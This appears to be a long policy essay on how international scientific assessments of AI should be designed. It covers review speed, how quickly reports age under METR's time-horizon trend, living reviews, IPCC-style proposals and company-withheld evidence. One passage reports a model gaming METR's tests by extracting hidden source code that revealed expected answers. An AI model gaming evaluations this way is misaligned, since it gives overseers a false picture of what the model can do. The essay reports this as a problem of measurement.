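The IPCC's review periods are long because it invites comments from the whole world. It gave experts from 10 August to 2 October 2026 to comment on the first draft of its next physical science volume. Writers then have to deal with the comments. The 2021 volume received nearly 400 for every drafting author. At ten minutes per comment, each author's share would have taken more than a week and a half of full-time work, not counting any rewriting.

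A small body can complete peer review much faster. In effect, a rapid panel wrote the InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC, with 12 members and four months to report. Twelve outside experts reviewed the draft in August 2010, two more scientists checked that the panel had considered their comments, and the Council met its deadline of 30 August. The Council named the reviewers but kept their comments confidential, so outsiders can't see what changed in response.

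Publishing the comments and replies would have taken little extra time, and the glacier case shows why it's worthwhile. A panel with eight weeks could give six reviewers one week to comment. Someone who didn't write the report would then pick out the comments that might change a conclusion, and the panel would have another week to answer those in writing. Six reviewers won't catch everything, but a serious objection is less likely to get lost among six sets of comments than among thousands. The panel should publish the reviewers' names and the replies with the report.

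Officials can comment during the same week. They may notice an unsupported claim, as India's officials did, and they know which sentences a minister might misread. When a single government has commissioned the report, officials can also use their comments to pressure the panel, so the panel should publish those comments too.

A rapid panel should drop government approval. At the IPCC, the approval meeting alone takes about a week and often ends with an all-night session. The InterAcademy Council says this can give the most influence to the delegates with the most endurance and the countries with the largest delegations. According to Hughes, some delegates from poorer countries, whose travel the IPCC pays for, have had to leave before the end.

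If a panel has only a few days, outsiders can review its report after publication. The panel should state plainly in the first version that no outsider has checked it, and promise a corrected version by a fixed date, with a list of changes. Reviewing after publication works best when the first decision is easy to reverse, such as a temporary warning about a model. It works badly for a law or a permanent repeal, because officials may have acted on a mistake before the correction appears. The panel should therefore send the correction directly to everyone who received the original advice.

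## How quickly an AI assessment goes out of date

An AI report that passes every check can still mislead someone who reads it a year later. The age of its evidence is the publication lag plus the time since publication. The 2026 safety report came out on 3 February with evidence from before December 2025. An official who reads it in early December 2026 is relying on evidence at least a year old, although the report has been out for only ten months.

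How far out of date an assessment becomes in a year depends on how fast its subject changes. For AI, the usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person.

### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For the rest, it relies mainly on experts' estimates. An AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the probability p of success falls as the task length t grows:

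log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log t

The constants a and b differ from model to model. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is the length t at which log t = a/b.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about two hours. The agent is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it finishes. The people METR hires come to each task without background, as a new contractor would, so two hours of their work is not equal to two hours of an experienced employee's. Succeeding half the time is also not very reliable, and the horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page based on METR's data, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

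Still, no other measure covers so many years in units an official can picture. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main steps. The model behind the first ChatGPT could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026.

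### The ageing formula

Suppose the time horizon is H at a report's evidence cut-off and doubles every d months. L months after the cut-off, it is H × 2^(L/d), so the report understates it by a factor of 2^(L/d). The table shows this factor for the UN panel's doubling-time range of four to seven months and for two of METR's own estimates.

| Doubling time | Six months old | One year old | Two years old |
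|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 129 days (trend since 2023) | 2.7 | 7.1 | 51 |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 4.1 | 17 | About 300 |

The right row depends on the period over which the doubling time is measured. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. By October its estimate for the period since 2023 was 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert. The 129-day estimate is close to the fast end of the UN panel's range and is probably the best figure for a report published now. The confidence interval alone puts the factor for a one-year-old report between 5 and 11.

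The formula does fairly well on the first full safety report, whose writers stopped work in December 2024, the month o1 came out. Starting from 40 minutes, fourteen months of growth would give 2.7 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 7.5 hours with a four-month one. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, 18 times the 40-minute starting point. The 7.5-hour projection falls within the estimate's confidence interval, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours.

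A body can also use the formula to decide where to save time. Publishing more often gains much more than rushing the last weeks of review. An annual report with a two-month publication lag is 14 months old when the next edition replaces it, and by then it understates the time horizon by a factor of 4 to 11. Cutting the lag to one month lowers that factor only to between 3.6 and 9.5, while keeping the lag but publishing every six months lowers it to between 2.2 and 4.

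Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, which adds a further delay that publishers can't control. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. A report limited to public models is therefore more out of date than its cut-off date suggests.

### Why the curve should not run for six years

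Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, the formula's results differ by a factor of 210 depending on whether the doubling time is seven months or four. Starting from 12 hours, doubling every seven months would give tasks that take a person about seven and a half working years, while doubling every four months would give tasks that take nearly 1,600 working years. METR's data can't show which result is more accurate, because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long.

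Cheating makes the measurements less reliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it sometimes exploited flaws in the test instead of doing the work. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

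METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November and warned that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

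The doubling time can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, though perhaps not for tasks whose results are hard to check. Forecasting even one year ahead is difficult. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. By February of that year, Opus 4.6 had already achieved more than half the doublings needed to reach it.

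AI's own contribution to research might shorten the doubling time further. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's scores on a general index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. If the growth of time horizons sped up as much, they would lengthen about 40-fold a year instead of 7-fold. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Which explanation is right hardly matters for a report that will be replaced next year, but it matters a great deal for a long forecast, because spending can't keep accelerating for six years.

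Multiplying the horizon by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The formula shows how far a number in a report has fallen behind, but not how much more dangerous or useful AI has become.

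### Testing what past reports said

The first full safety report, from January 2025, judged that general-purpose AI could not independently carry out long projects, such as several days of programming or research. By METR's tests, the judgment about programming is now out of date. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 17 hours, or two working days, though the confidence interval was 8.5 to 55 hours.

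The part about research has stayed accurate for longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The agents still failed at most of these tasks, so they can't be relied on for research that would take a person a week.

A year later, the 2026 edition reported that agents could reliably complete programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. By April the same Mythos model could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. That is a sixfold increase in about five months, whereas the formula would predict roughly a doubling. Some of the increase may come from METR's change of tasks in January, which raised its estimates for several recent models, and the confidence interval is again wide (1.6 to 6.7 hours).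 But even the low end is three times the figure in a report that had been out for only about two months.

The same edition's statement that AI systems could not yet pose a risk of loss of control looked less certain after the Hugging Face breach that summer. People did stop the agents, so the statement has not clearly been proved false. But an official who read it in August without knowing about the breach would have been far too relaxed about the risk.

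The July report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the most recent of the three, but its account of AI's mathematical ability is already out of date. It relied on results from the International Mathematical Olympiad and FrontierMath. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The scores were accurate in July, but they came from problems with known answers, so they gave readers little indication of how close AI was to solving an open one.

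The panel also listed weaknesses without giving numbers, including factual errors, uneven performance across languages, and trouble with complex projects. OpenAI's October figures suggest that the trouble with complex projects persists. Vague statements are less likely to go out of date than precise ones, but they are also less useful to someone who has to set a legal threshold.

Naam calculates that in real work, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Projections from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also argues that the length of tasks AI can complete at this success rate has grown far more slowly at OpenAI than such projections imply.

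OpenAI's own figures suggest that progress is faster at lower levels of reliability. Its agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the task length they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. A statement about what AI can do reliably in an office may therefore go out of date more slowly than a benchmark score, though it will still do so faster than most laws.

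### The National Security Commission on AI

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Congress had created the commission in August 2018, with 15 members and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as chair. It closed in October 2021.

The commission could not assess AI systems that hundreds of millions of people would soon use for writing, programming and personal advice, because even the first ChatGPT model, with its horizon of 30 seconds, was released too late. Anyone who consulted the report in 2023 would have learned little about what the systems then in the news could do.

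Its list of threats has lasted much better. The commission warned about AI-made disinformation, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems, and the misuse of biotechnology. More than five years later, these are all still on governments' agendas. The commission also warned that the United States depended too heavily on chips made in Taiwan. The UN panel made a closely related point in July 2026, when it listed the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC among the single suppliers that each hold at least 80% of the world market for a step in making advanced AI.

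But the list was incomplete. The UN panel links several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that flatter their users and reinforce false beliefs. An assessor in 2021 had little reason to look for this harm, because few people then had long conversations with chatbots.

The commission published an interim report in 2019 and sets of recommendations during 2020, and Congress passed some of the recommendations before the final report appeared in 2021. This reduced the delay, but the greater weakness was that once the commission had closed, nobody had a duty to revise its report when ChatGPT arrived. A privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, continued some of the work.

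### What ages slowly

Test scores, time horizons and statements that AI can't do something go out of date within months, while kinds of risk, gaps in method and the reasons for uncertainty last for years. One lasting example is the UN panel's explanation of why AI is hard to test: models may have memorised the answers to public tests, many tests have become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one, and developers know more about their systems than outsiders do. More examples of the last two problems have appeared since July. METR had to find harder tasks, and before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

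One document can contain both findings that date quickly and findings that last. In the safety report's second key update, Bengio and the writing team reported that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year before, and that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. Both figures need regular replacement. The update also explained that nobody knows how well safeguards work in practice because developers release and change models too quickly for anyone to test them under realistic conditions. That explanation was as true in December 2026 as it had been in November 2025.

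Speed matters most for decisions that need current measurements, but these usually take up a small part of a long report, which weakens the overall case for speed. A legislator deciding whether to protect whistleblowers, or whether to make companies report accidents, needs to understand why outsiders lack information, and a careful account from two years ago will serve nearly as well as a new one. A year-old report could do harm, however, if a regulator used it to decide which models need extra safeguards this spring.

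Authors can also keep the parts that date quickly useful for longer. If they give the date and recent growth rate of each measurement, a reader can roughly estimate its current value. "Forty minutes in December 2024, doubling every four to seven months" would have stayed useful for at least a year. They could also avoid flat statements that AI can't do something, and say what result would show that it now can.

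### Updates on a schedule, and updates after an event

The simplest remedy is to publish updates on fixed dates, as the safety report's team was trying to do with its key updates in 2025. Officials can plan around the dates, and the team can book reviewers early. But important results rarely coincide with those dates, and when little has changed, the team may feel they have to fill the pages anyway.

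Instead, a body can update its assessment in response to an event, as the UN panel did after the OpenAI incident. Defining the trigger in advance helps, because otherwise the authors or their sponsor can decide that an awkward result doesn't count. An obvious trigger would be a large rise in the longest time horizon. At the evidence cutoff for the 2026 safety report, the longest was about five hours, so a trigger set at a fourfold rise would have prompted an update at about 20 hours.

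That rule would have worked badly. The estimate for Mythos Preview was just under 20 hours, with an interval that included both 10 and 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed or failed depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR also skips some models, and by May 2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

A better trigger would combine several kinds of evidence and leave the decision to a named person with a deadline. For example, the chair could have two weeks to decide whether a new result or incident contradicts one of the report's main findings, and be required to publish the answer either way. This would take little work when the answer is no. Such a trigger would also have covered the Hugging Face breach, which didn't depend on test scores.

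### Living reviews

Medical researchers have a more ambitious solution, the living systematic review. Reviewers keep the question and method fixed, repeat their search for studies at short intervals, often monthly, and revise the conclusions when new studies justify it. They usually reserve this for questions that matter to a current decision, where the evidence is weak and more is likely to arrive soon.

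The World Health Organization's advice on drugs for Covid-19 shows the benefit of updating guidance as evidence arrives. In November 2020 it advised against giving remdesivir to hospital patients, because trials had not shown that the drug helped them. In April 2022, after a new trial, it recommended remdesivir for people with milder illness who were at high risk of ending up in hospital. It published both decisions in successive versions of the same guideline, so doctors did not have to wait years for a new edition.

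AI meets all three of the usual conditions for a living review, but new evidence about AI differs from new evidence in medicine. A new medical trial often tests the same drug against the same disease as earlier trials, so reviewers can combine the results to get a more precise answer. A new AI result usually concerns a different model, and sometimes a different test, so it replaces the old answer instead of refining it. Living reviews therefore suit the parts of an AI report that are lists or measurements, such as test scores, serious incidents and companies' safety frameworks. They suit a chapter on the causes of uncertainty much less well, since each revision would take up reviewers' time and change little.

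METR's web page on time horizons works much like a living review and shows some of the drawbacks. In March 2026 METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered its figure for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. Any briefing that had used the first number was now wrong. When Metavert checked the page in October, it had no new measurements since May. The models had become too capable for the test, but readers of a page that is supposed to stay current can easily take a lack of updates to mean that nothing has changed.

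Revisions can create a false trend. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. An official who compared the old page with the new one might have concluded that AI progress had sped up, although the models had not changed.

Constant revision also takes people away from other work, which may be one reason why the safety report's key updates seem to have stopped. Each new version needs reviewers, and people who have just read one draft may decline the next or read it less carefully. A body that can't have every change reviewed should revise less often, number its versions, and state with each new figure whether AI has changed or only the way of measuring it.

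## Whether assessment methods from other sciences suit AI

Living reviews come from medicine, but designers of AI assessments have borrowed more from climate science. Two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. Mustafa Suleyman is a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) added a list of design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

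### The argument for an "IPCC for AI"

With its unstated assumptions filled in, the argument has four premises:

1. Governments can't act together on a danger until they share an account of the evidence.
2. The IPCC gave them such an account of climate change, and agreement followed.
3. Governments have no such account of AI.
4. A body designed like the IPCC could supply one.

Many people who study AI assessments accept that shared evidence must precede collective action. Pouget and colleagues call such evidence "a necessary precondition for progress" on climate, biodiversity and radiation. In Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University makes a similar claim about global commitments on AI.

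But governments sometimes act before a shared assessment is available. At Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak secured a commitment from large technology companies to test their most advanced models under government supervision before release, as Forbes' *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* describes. The first shared assessment was still six months away. That agreement required governments to give up very little, though. A government that had to give up revenue or a military advantage would probably want much firmer evidence.

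The history of climate negotiations only partly supports the claim that the IPCC led to agreement. Governments were already considering a treaty when they set the panel up, and Hughes notes that its original 1988 mandate covered what a climate convention might contain. The panel reported in 1990, the General Assembly opened treaty negotiations the same year, and these produced the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. The report gave negotiators common facts to work from, but there is no way to test whether they would have agreed without it.

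Policy decisions have also influenced scientific assessments. The Paris Agreement of 2015 mentioned a limit of 1.5°C, and governments then invited the IPCC to write its special report on that amount of warming.

The IPCC that reported before the 1992 treaty also differed from the one people now propose to copy. It finished its first assessment in 21 months, and its mandate included making recommendations, a task governments later moved to the treaty negotiators. Suleyman and Schmidt, by contrast, consider staying out of policy one of the IPCC's main strengths. If the early panel helped bring about the treaty, its speed and freedom to suggest responses may have been part of the reason.

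A review can also have influence without the IPCC's structure. The UK government commissioned the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, published in 2006. Pouget and colleagues report that the UN drew on it in its work, although the review had no formal link to the UN.

The premise that governments had no shared account of AI was fair in 2023. They have since gained the safety report and the UN panel, and the largest remaining gap is the evidence that companies hold. Suleyman and Schmidt expected a trusted panel to help close this gap even without legal powers, because it would create expectations about sharing. Suleyman and colleagues added that the panel should protect companies' intellectual property so that all the major developers would share information in detail. Suleyman and Amodei both ran companies that such a panel would assess. They knew what might persuade a developer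 to share, but they also had an interest in letting companies set the terms of disclosure.

The premise about copying the IPCC's design is the weakest, partly because the proposals don't copy it. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists and researchers in charge, with no diplomats, whereas the IPCC's governing body consists of governments. Suleyman and colleagues also wanted the new panel to help develop measures of AI where none existed. The IPCC doesn't do that kind of research, and an institute that tests models would do it better than a panel that reads studies. "IPCC for AI" has mostly meant a permanent body of independent experts, which could adopt many or few of the IPCC's procedures.

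Both proposals are also meant to keep the body out of politics. *Governing Emerging Technologies Globally* (Olugbade and McCarthy) draws on research that finds such panels inherently political, because they work between science and government. The votes and disputes over the UN panel's membership and secretariat support that view. Governments and companies will argue about who sits on the panel and who pays for it, but keeping them from changing the findings is a realistic aim.

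### The case against any such body

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, the think tank that later criticised the National Academies' climate study, opposed the idea of an IPCC-style panel for AI in Forbes soon after the Bletchley Park summit. It listed common criticisms of the IPCC: that its reports are too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill author teams with people who share their ideology. It also warned that an AI panel could go beyond summarising research and end up approving models before companies sell them.

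The IPCC's critics disagree about whether it is too pessimistic. Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite accusation, that the search for political compromise has made its predictions too optimistic. The language-model comparison of IPCC summaries with the underlying evidence gives the think tank's criticism slight support, since it found that the summaries lean towards the severe end of the scientific range but stay within it.

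Pressure to conform is a more serious worry in assessments of AI, because forecasters from different disciplines have made the same mistakes. But most of those mistakes were underestimates of how fast AI would progress, so an AI panel's consensus might well be too reassuring.

The complaint about author teams also has some basis. Hughes explains that some governments select among their country's candidates before sending names to the IPCC. The working groups' officers then choose from many countries' lists, which limits any one government's influence. A government acting alone has far more control, as the US Energy Department showed when it picked five sceptics for its review. Abolishing international panels would leave more of the work to reviews like that one.

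Three years later, neither the safety report's team nor the UN panel has any power over the release of models. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a committee of British MPs has now proposed a regulator that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The regulator would be separate from the AI Security Institute, which would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk society should accept. Opponents of regulation are probably right that good evidence of danger makes such laws more likely, but they can oppose the laws without opposing the collection of evidence.

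The think tank also has to explain what governments would use instead of an assessment. Without one, most officials would depend on the companies' own accounts and on whichever experts they happened to know.

### How AI differs from climate

Climate assessment has worked as well as it has partly because of its subject. The table compares climate science and AI on six conditions that make assessment easier.

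| Condition | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable object of study | The physics stays the same between reports | Developers replace their best systems within months |
| Agreed measurements | Standard units for temperature and gases | Tests wear out, and scores on new ones aren't comparable |
| Mature theory | Physics links emissions to warming | No theory reliably predicts what the next model will be able to do |
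| Public data | Mostly public, with gaps in poorer regions | Companies keep much of the best data |
| Peer-reviewed literature | Very large on physical science, thinner on policy | Much important work appears only as preprints or company reports |
| Limited strategic rivalry | Governments dispute costs and blame | Companies and states compete over the technology itself |

The lack of agreed measurements causes the most trouble from one report to the next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master almost any new test, so researchers write a harder one with a different scale. A high score can also mean little, since by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. METR's time horizon makes it easier to compare models across years, but its newest estimates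 are too uncertain for it to solve the problem.

Researchers don't agree on how to classify the risks either. Fournier-Tombs notes that a database at MIT lists about 1,600 of them in seven domains. The European Union's AI Act sorts risks by severity, while the US standards institute sorts them by who or what they harm. If assessors change categories every year, a government can't tell whether its policy has reduced a risk. Assessors could keep a short list of measures the same in every edition and add new ones alongside it.

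These differences affect some parts of the IPCC's procedure much more than others. Line-by-line approval suits a subject that changes little while the text is being negotiated. A strong preference for journal articles makes sense only if journals publish research before it is out of date. Review editors, published comments and fixed meanings for words such as "likely" would work for both climate science and AI. However, an AI assessment should use "high confidence" sparingly, because findings often rest on measurements by only one company or research group.

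Climate is a messier subject than the comparison with AI suggests. Hughes reports a lack of data on some of the countries most vulnerable to climate change, and oil producers have fought over the IPCC's wording for decades. The IPCC's volume on cutting emissions is the most like an AI assessment because it covers technology, economics and human behaviour and relies on much more grey literature than the volume on physical science. People who design AI assessments would learn more from the people who wrote it than from the climate modellers.

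AI is also easier to study than the climate in some ways. A tester can copy a model, give it the same task a hundred times and change one condition at a time, whereas climate scientists have only one Earth to observe. A handful of companies hold most of the missing evidence about the leading models. If they agreed to share it, or the law required them to, assessors could collect it much faster than climate scientists can build weather stations in places that lack them.

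### The evidence that companies keep

In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister about AI systems that help to build their successors. According to a summary in the magazine Inc. Russia, the institute warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Officials and independent researchers may therefore learn what AI can do only after a long delay.

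METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows how much outsiders can see when a company cooperates, and how much of that they can share. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of its access. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and efficiency, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information.

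METR then wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything from it before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR kept the right to state how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

The redactions matter most where the evidence is hard to interpret. METR found no sign that a shortage of computing, data or new methods would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't follow those changes or judge whether one more document might have changed METR's understanding again.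 They can still read that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express reported. That figure is much weaker evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews.

A company's public reports can also give the wrong impression. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because a staff survey was small and poorly framed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied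 substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see. An assessor who took either report at face value would have misled governments, and reviewers could not easily have caught the error.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says the material was redacted because it is commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The worry about helping competitors is plausible, since a method that speeds up research in one laboratory would probably work in another. Climate scientists rarely face this worry, because publishing temperature records doesn't add to warming. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would help a competitor.

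Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, citing the same two concerns. Byrne (2026) replied that day that the case against publishing the report did not apply to showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. White had given no separate reason in the letter for refusing a confidential copy. The obvious risk is a leak, which becomes more likely with each reader, but METR's staff had already seen the material without any known leak.

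### Passing evidence on without publishing it

Pouget and colleagues suggest that companies give sensitive data to a trusted intermediary. The intermediary would filter the data, combine them with other companies' figures and remove identifying details before passing the result to assessors. The intermediary could be an evaluator such as METR, or a government testing institute.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose in its public report, but they had no editorial control over that report.

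An international assessment could use a similar arrangement:

1. The assessors send the intermediary a precise question, such as how many months pass between a model's first internal use and its release.
2. Each company answers in the same form and lets the intermediary inspect the records behind the answer.
3. The intermediary combines the answers and lists what it asked for and was refused.
4. A second evaluator with the same access checks the result.
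5. The assessors print the result and tell readers that outsiders can't check it.

Combining the answers gives companies limited protection from one another. If n companies report figures with an average of m, a company that reported x can calculate its competitors' average as (nm − x)/(n − 1). With two companies, this is the competitor's exact figure. Suppose instead that four companies report gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 8 months. The published average is 5, and the company with the 3-month gap learns only that the other three average about 5.7. A range of 3 to 8 months would be more useful to an official, who needs to know about the longest gap, but it would reveal that gap to every competitor. The assessors and companies should agree which figure to publish before anyone hands over data.

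Secrecy inside the intermediary also makes errors harder to catch. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer colleagues can check the work, so the second evaluator is worth the extra trouble.

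An intermediary needs some independence from the companies it studies. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. The greater threat to its independence is that companies can stop inviting it. METR criticised Anthropic's February report and still got deep access that summer, so criticism doesn't always end the relationship, but another company might react differently.

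Government institutes have more standing, and their findings can reach ministers quickly. The AI Security Institute (2026) sent its letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and he cited it before a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, while stressing that it remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute's judgement still relied partly on the companies' accounts of themselves. It used data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers, and acknowledged that many of the figures were the developers' internal estimates.

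Institutes could send the same kind of judgement to international assessors and note whether they had run the tests themselves. The safety report currently can't cite unpublished findings from the AI Security Institute's testers, although most of the report's secretariat works at the institute.

Other governments, China in particular, may hesitate to rely on a British institute's findings about American companies. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Burnham is opening the institute's expertise to other countries. That may help a little, but letting institutes in two or three countries examine the same evidence would help more.

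All of this depends on companies continuing to cooperate. The Commons committee found that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models and that the AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation. The committee wants the institute to have legal powers to examine models. The usual objection is that companies speak less freely to anyone who can punish them. The committee's plan partly addresses this by giving enforcement to a separate regulator, although companies will worry that the institute's findings might reach that regulator.

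Companies that supply evidence for an assessment shouldn't help approve its text. In the IPCC's first two cycles, business groups could intervene during line-by-line approval. Hughes recounts that at a 1995 session, observers saw an American industry group interacting with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to delay progress. The IPCC then restricted such interventions. AI companies have even more at stake in an AI assessment, because it may name them.

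### What biodiversity assessment offers

IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, resembles the IPCC but is more flexible. Member states help set an assessment's aims, scope and outline. IPBES forms a working group for each subject and dissolves it when demand for the work ends, whereas the IPCC keeps the same three groups. IPBES authors may use journal articles, grey literature that they judge relevant and credible, and indigenous and local knowledge. They also seek the views of outside organisations more actively than the IPCC does.

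Temporary groups would suit AI well. A body could bring together specialists in cyberattacks for one report, and teachers and psychologists for another on children's use of chatbots, without keeping either group permanently.

Local knowledge could also help in assessing AI. A nurse in a rural clinic, for example, may notice that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in the local language long before anyone designs a test for it. Assessors could ask people like this to record the system, the date and what happened, and then have testers try to reproduce the problem. This would also give poorer countries a way to contribute evidence without publishing in journals.

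According to Pouget and colleagues, flexibility has made IPBES less consistent and less relevant to policy. A 2019 review suggested that it should do more to involve strategically important organisations and feed its work into policy. AI assessors could avoid some of the inconsistency by requiring every temporary group to use the same definitions and confidence scale. They do not need to adopt a government approval process, even in the less detailed form that IPBES uses.

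### What the radiation committee offers

UNSCEAR, the UN committee on atomic radiation, studies how much radiation people receive and how it affects them. Governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but the scientists decide the conclusions. The committee reports directly to the General Assembly, which passes resolutions acknowledging its work, so governments can formally recognise a report without having negotiated its wording.

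Pouget and colleagues thought in 2024 that this arrangement would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids the economic benefits of nuclear technology, and only 31 countries have seats on it. They recommended that the UN involve governments much more closely, as the IPCC does. The General Assembly instead created a panel whose findings don't need government approval, and which produced a report in 120 days. That is some evidence against the recommendation, but the US voted against the panel's members, which suggests that Pouget and colleagues were right to worry about political support.

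They also describe the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, in which scientists do most of the work and governments have little part. Its findings on climate change in Antarctica are robust, yet negotiations over protected areas in the Southern Ocean have continued since 2002. Governments' small role in the science may have weakened their commitment. But negotiations at which governments do approve the science also last for decades, so the cause may instead be that protection is costly for some of them.

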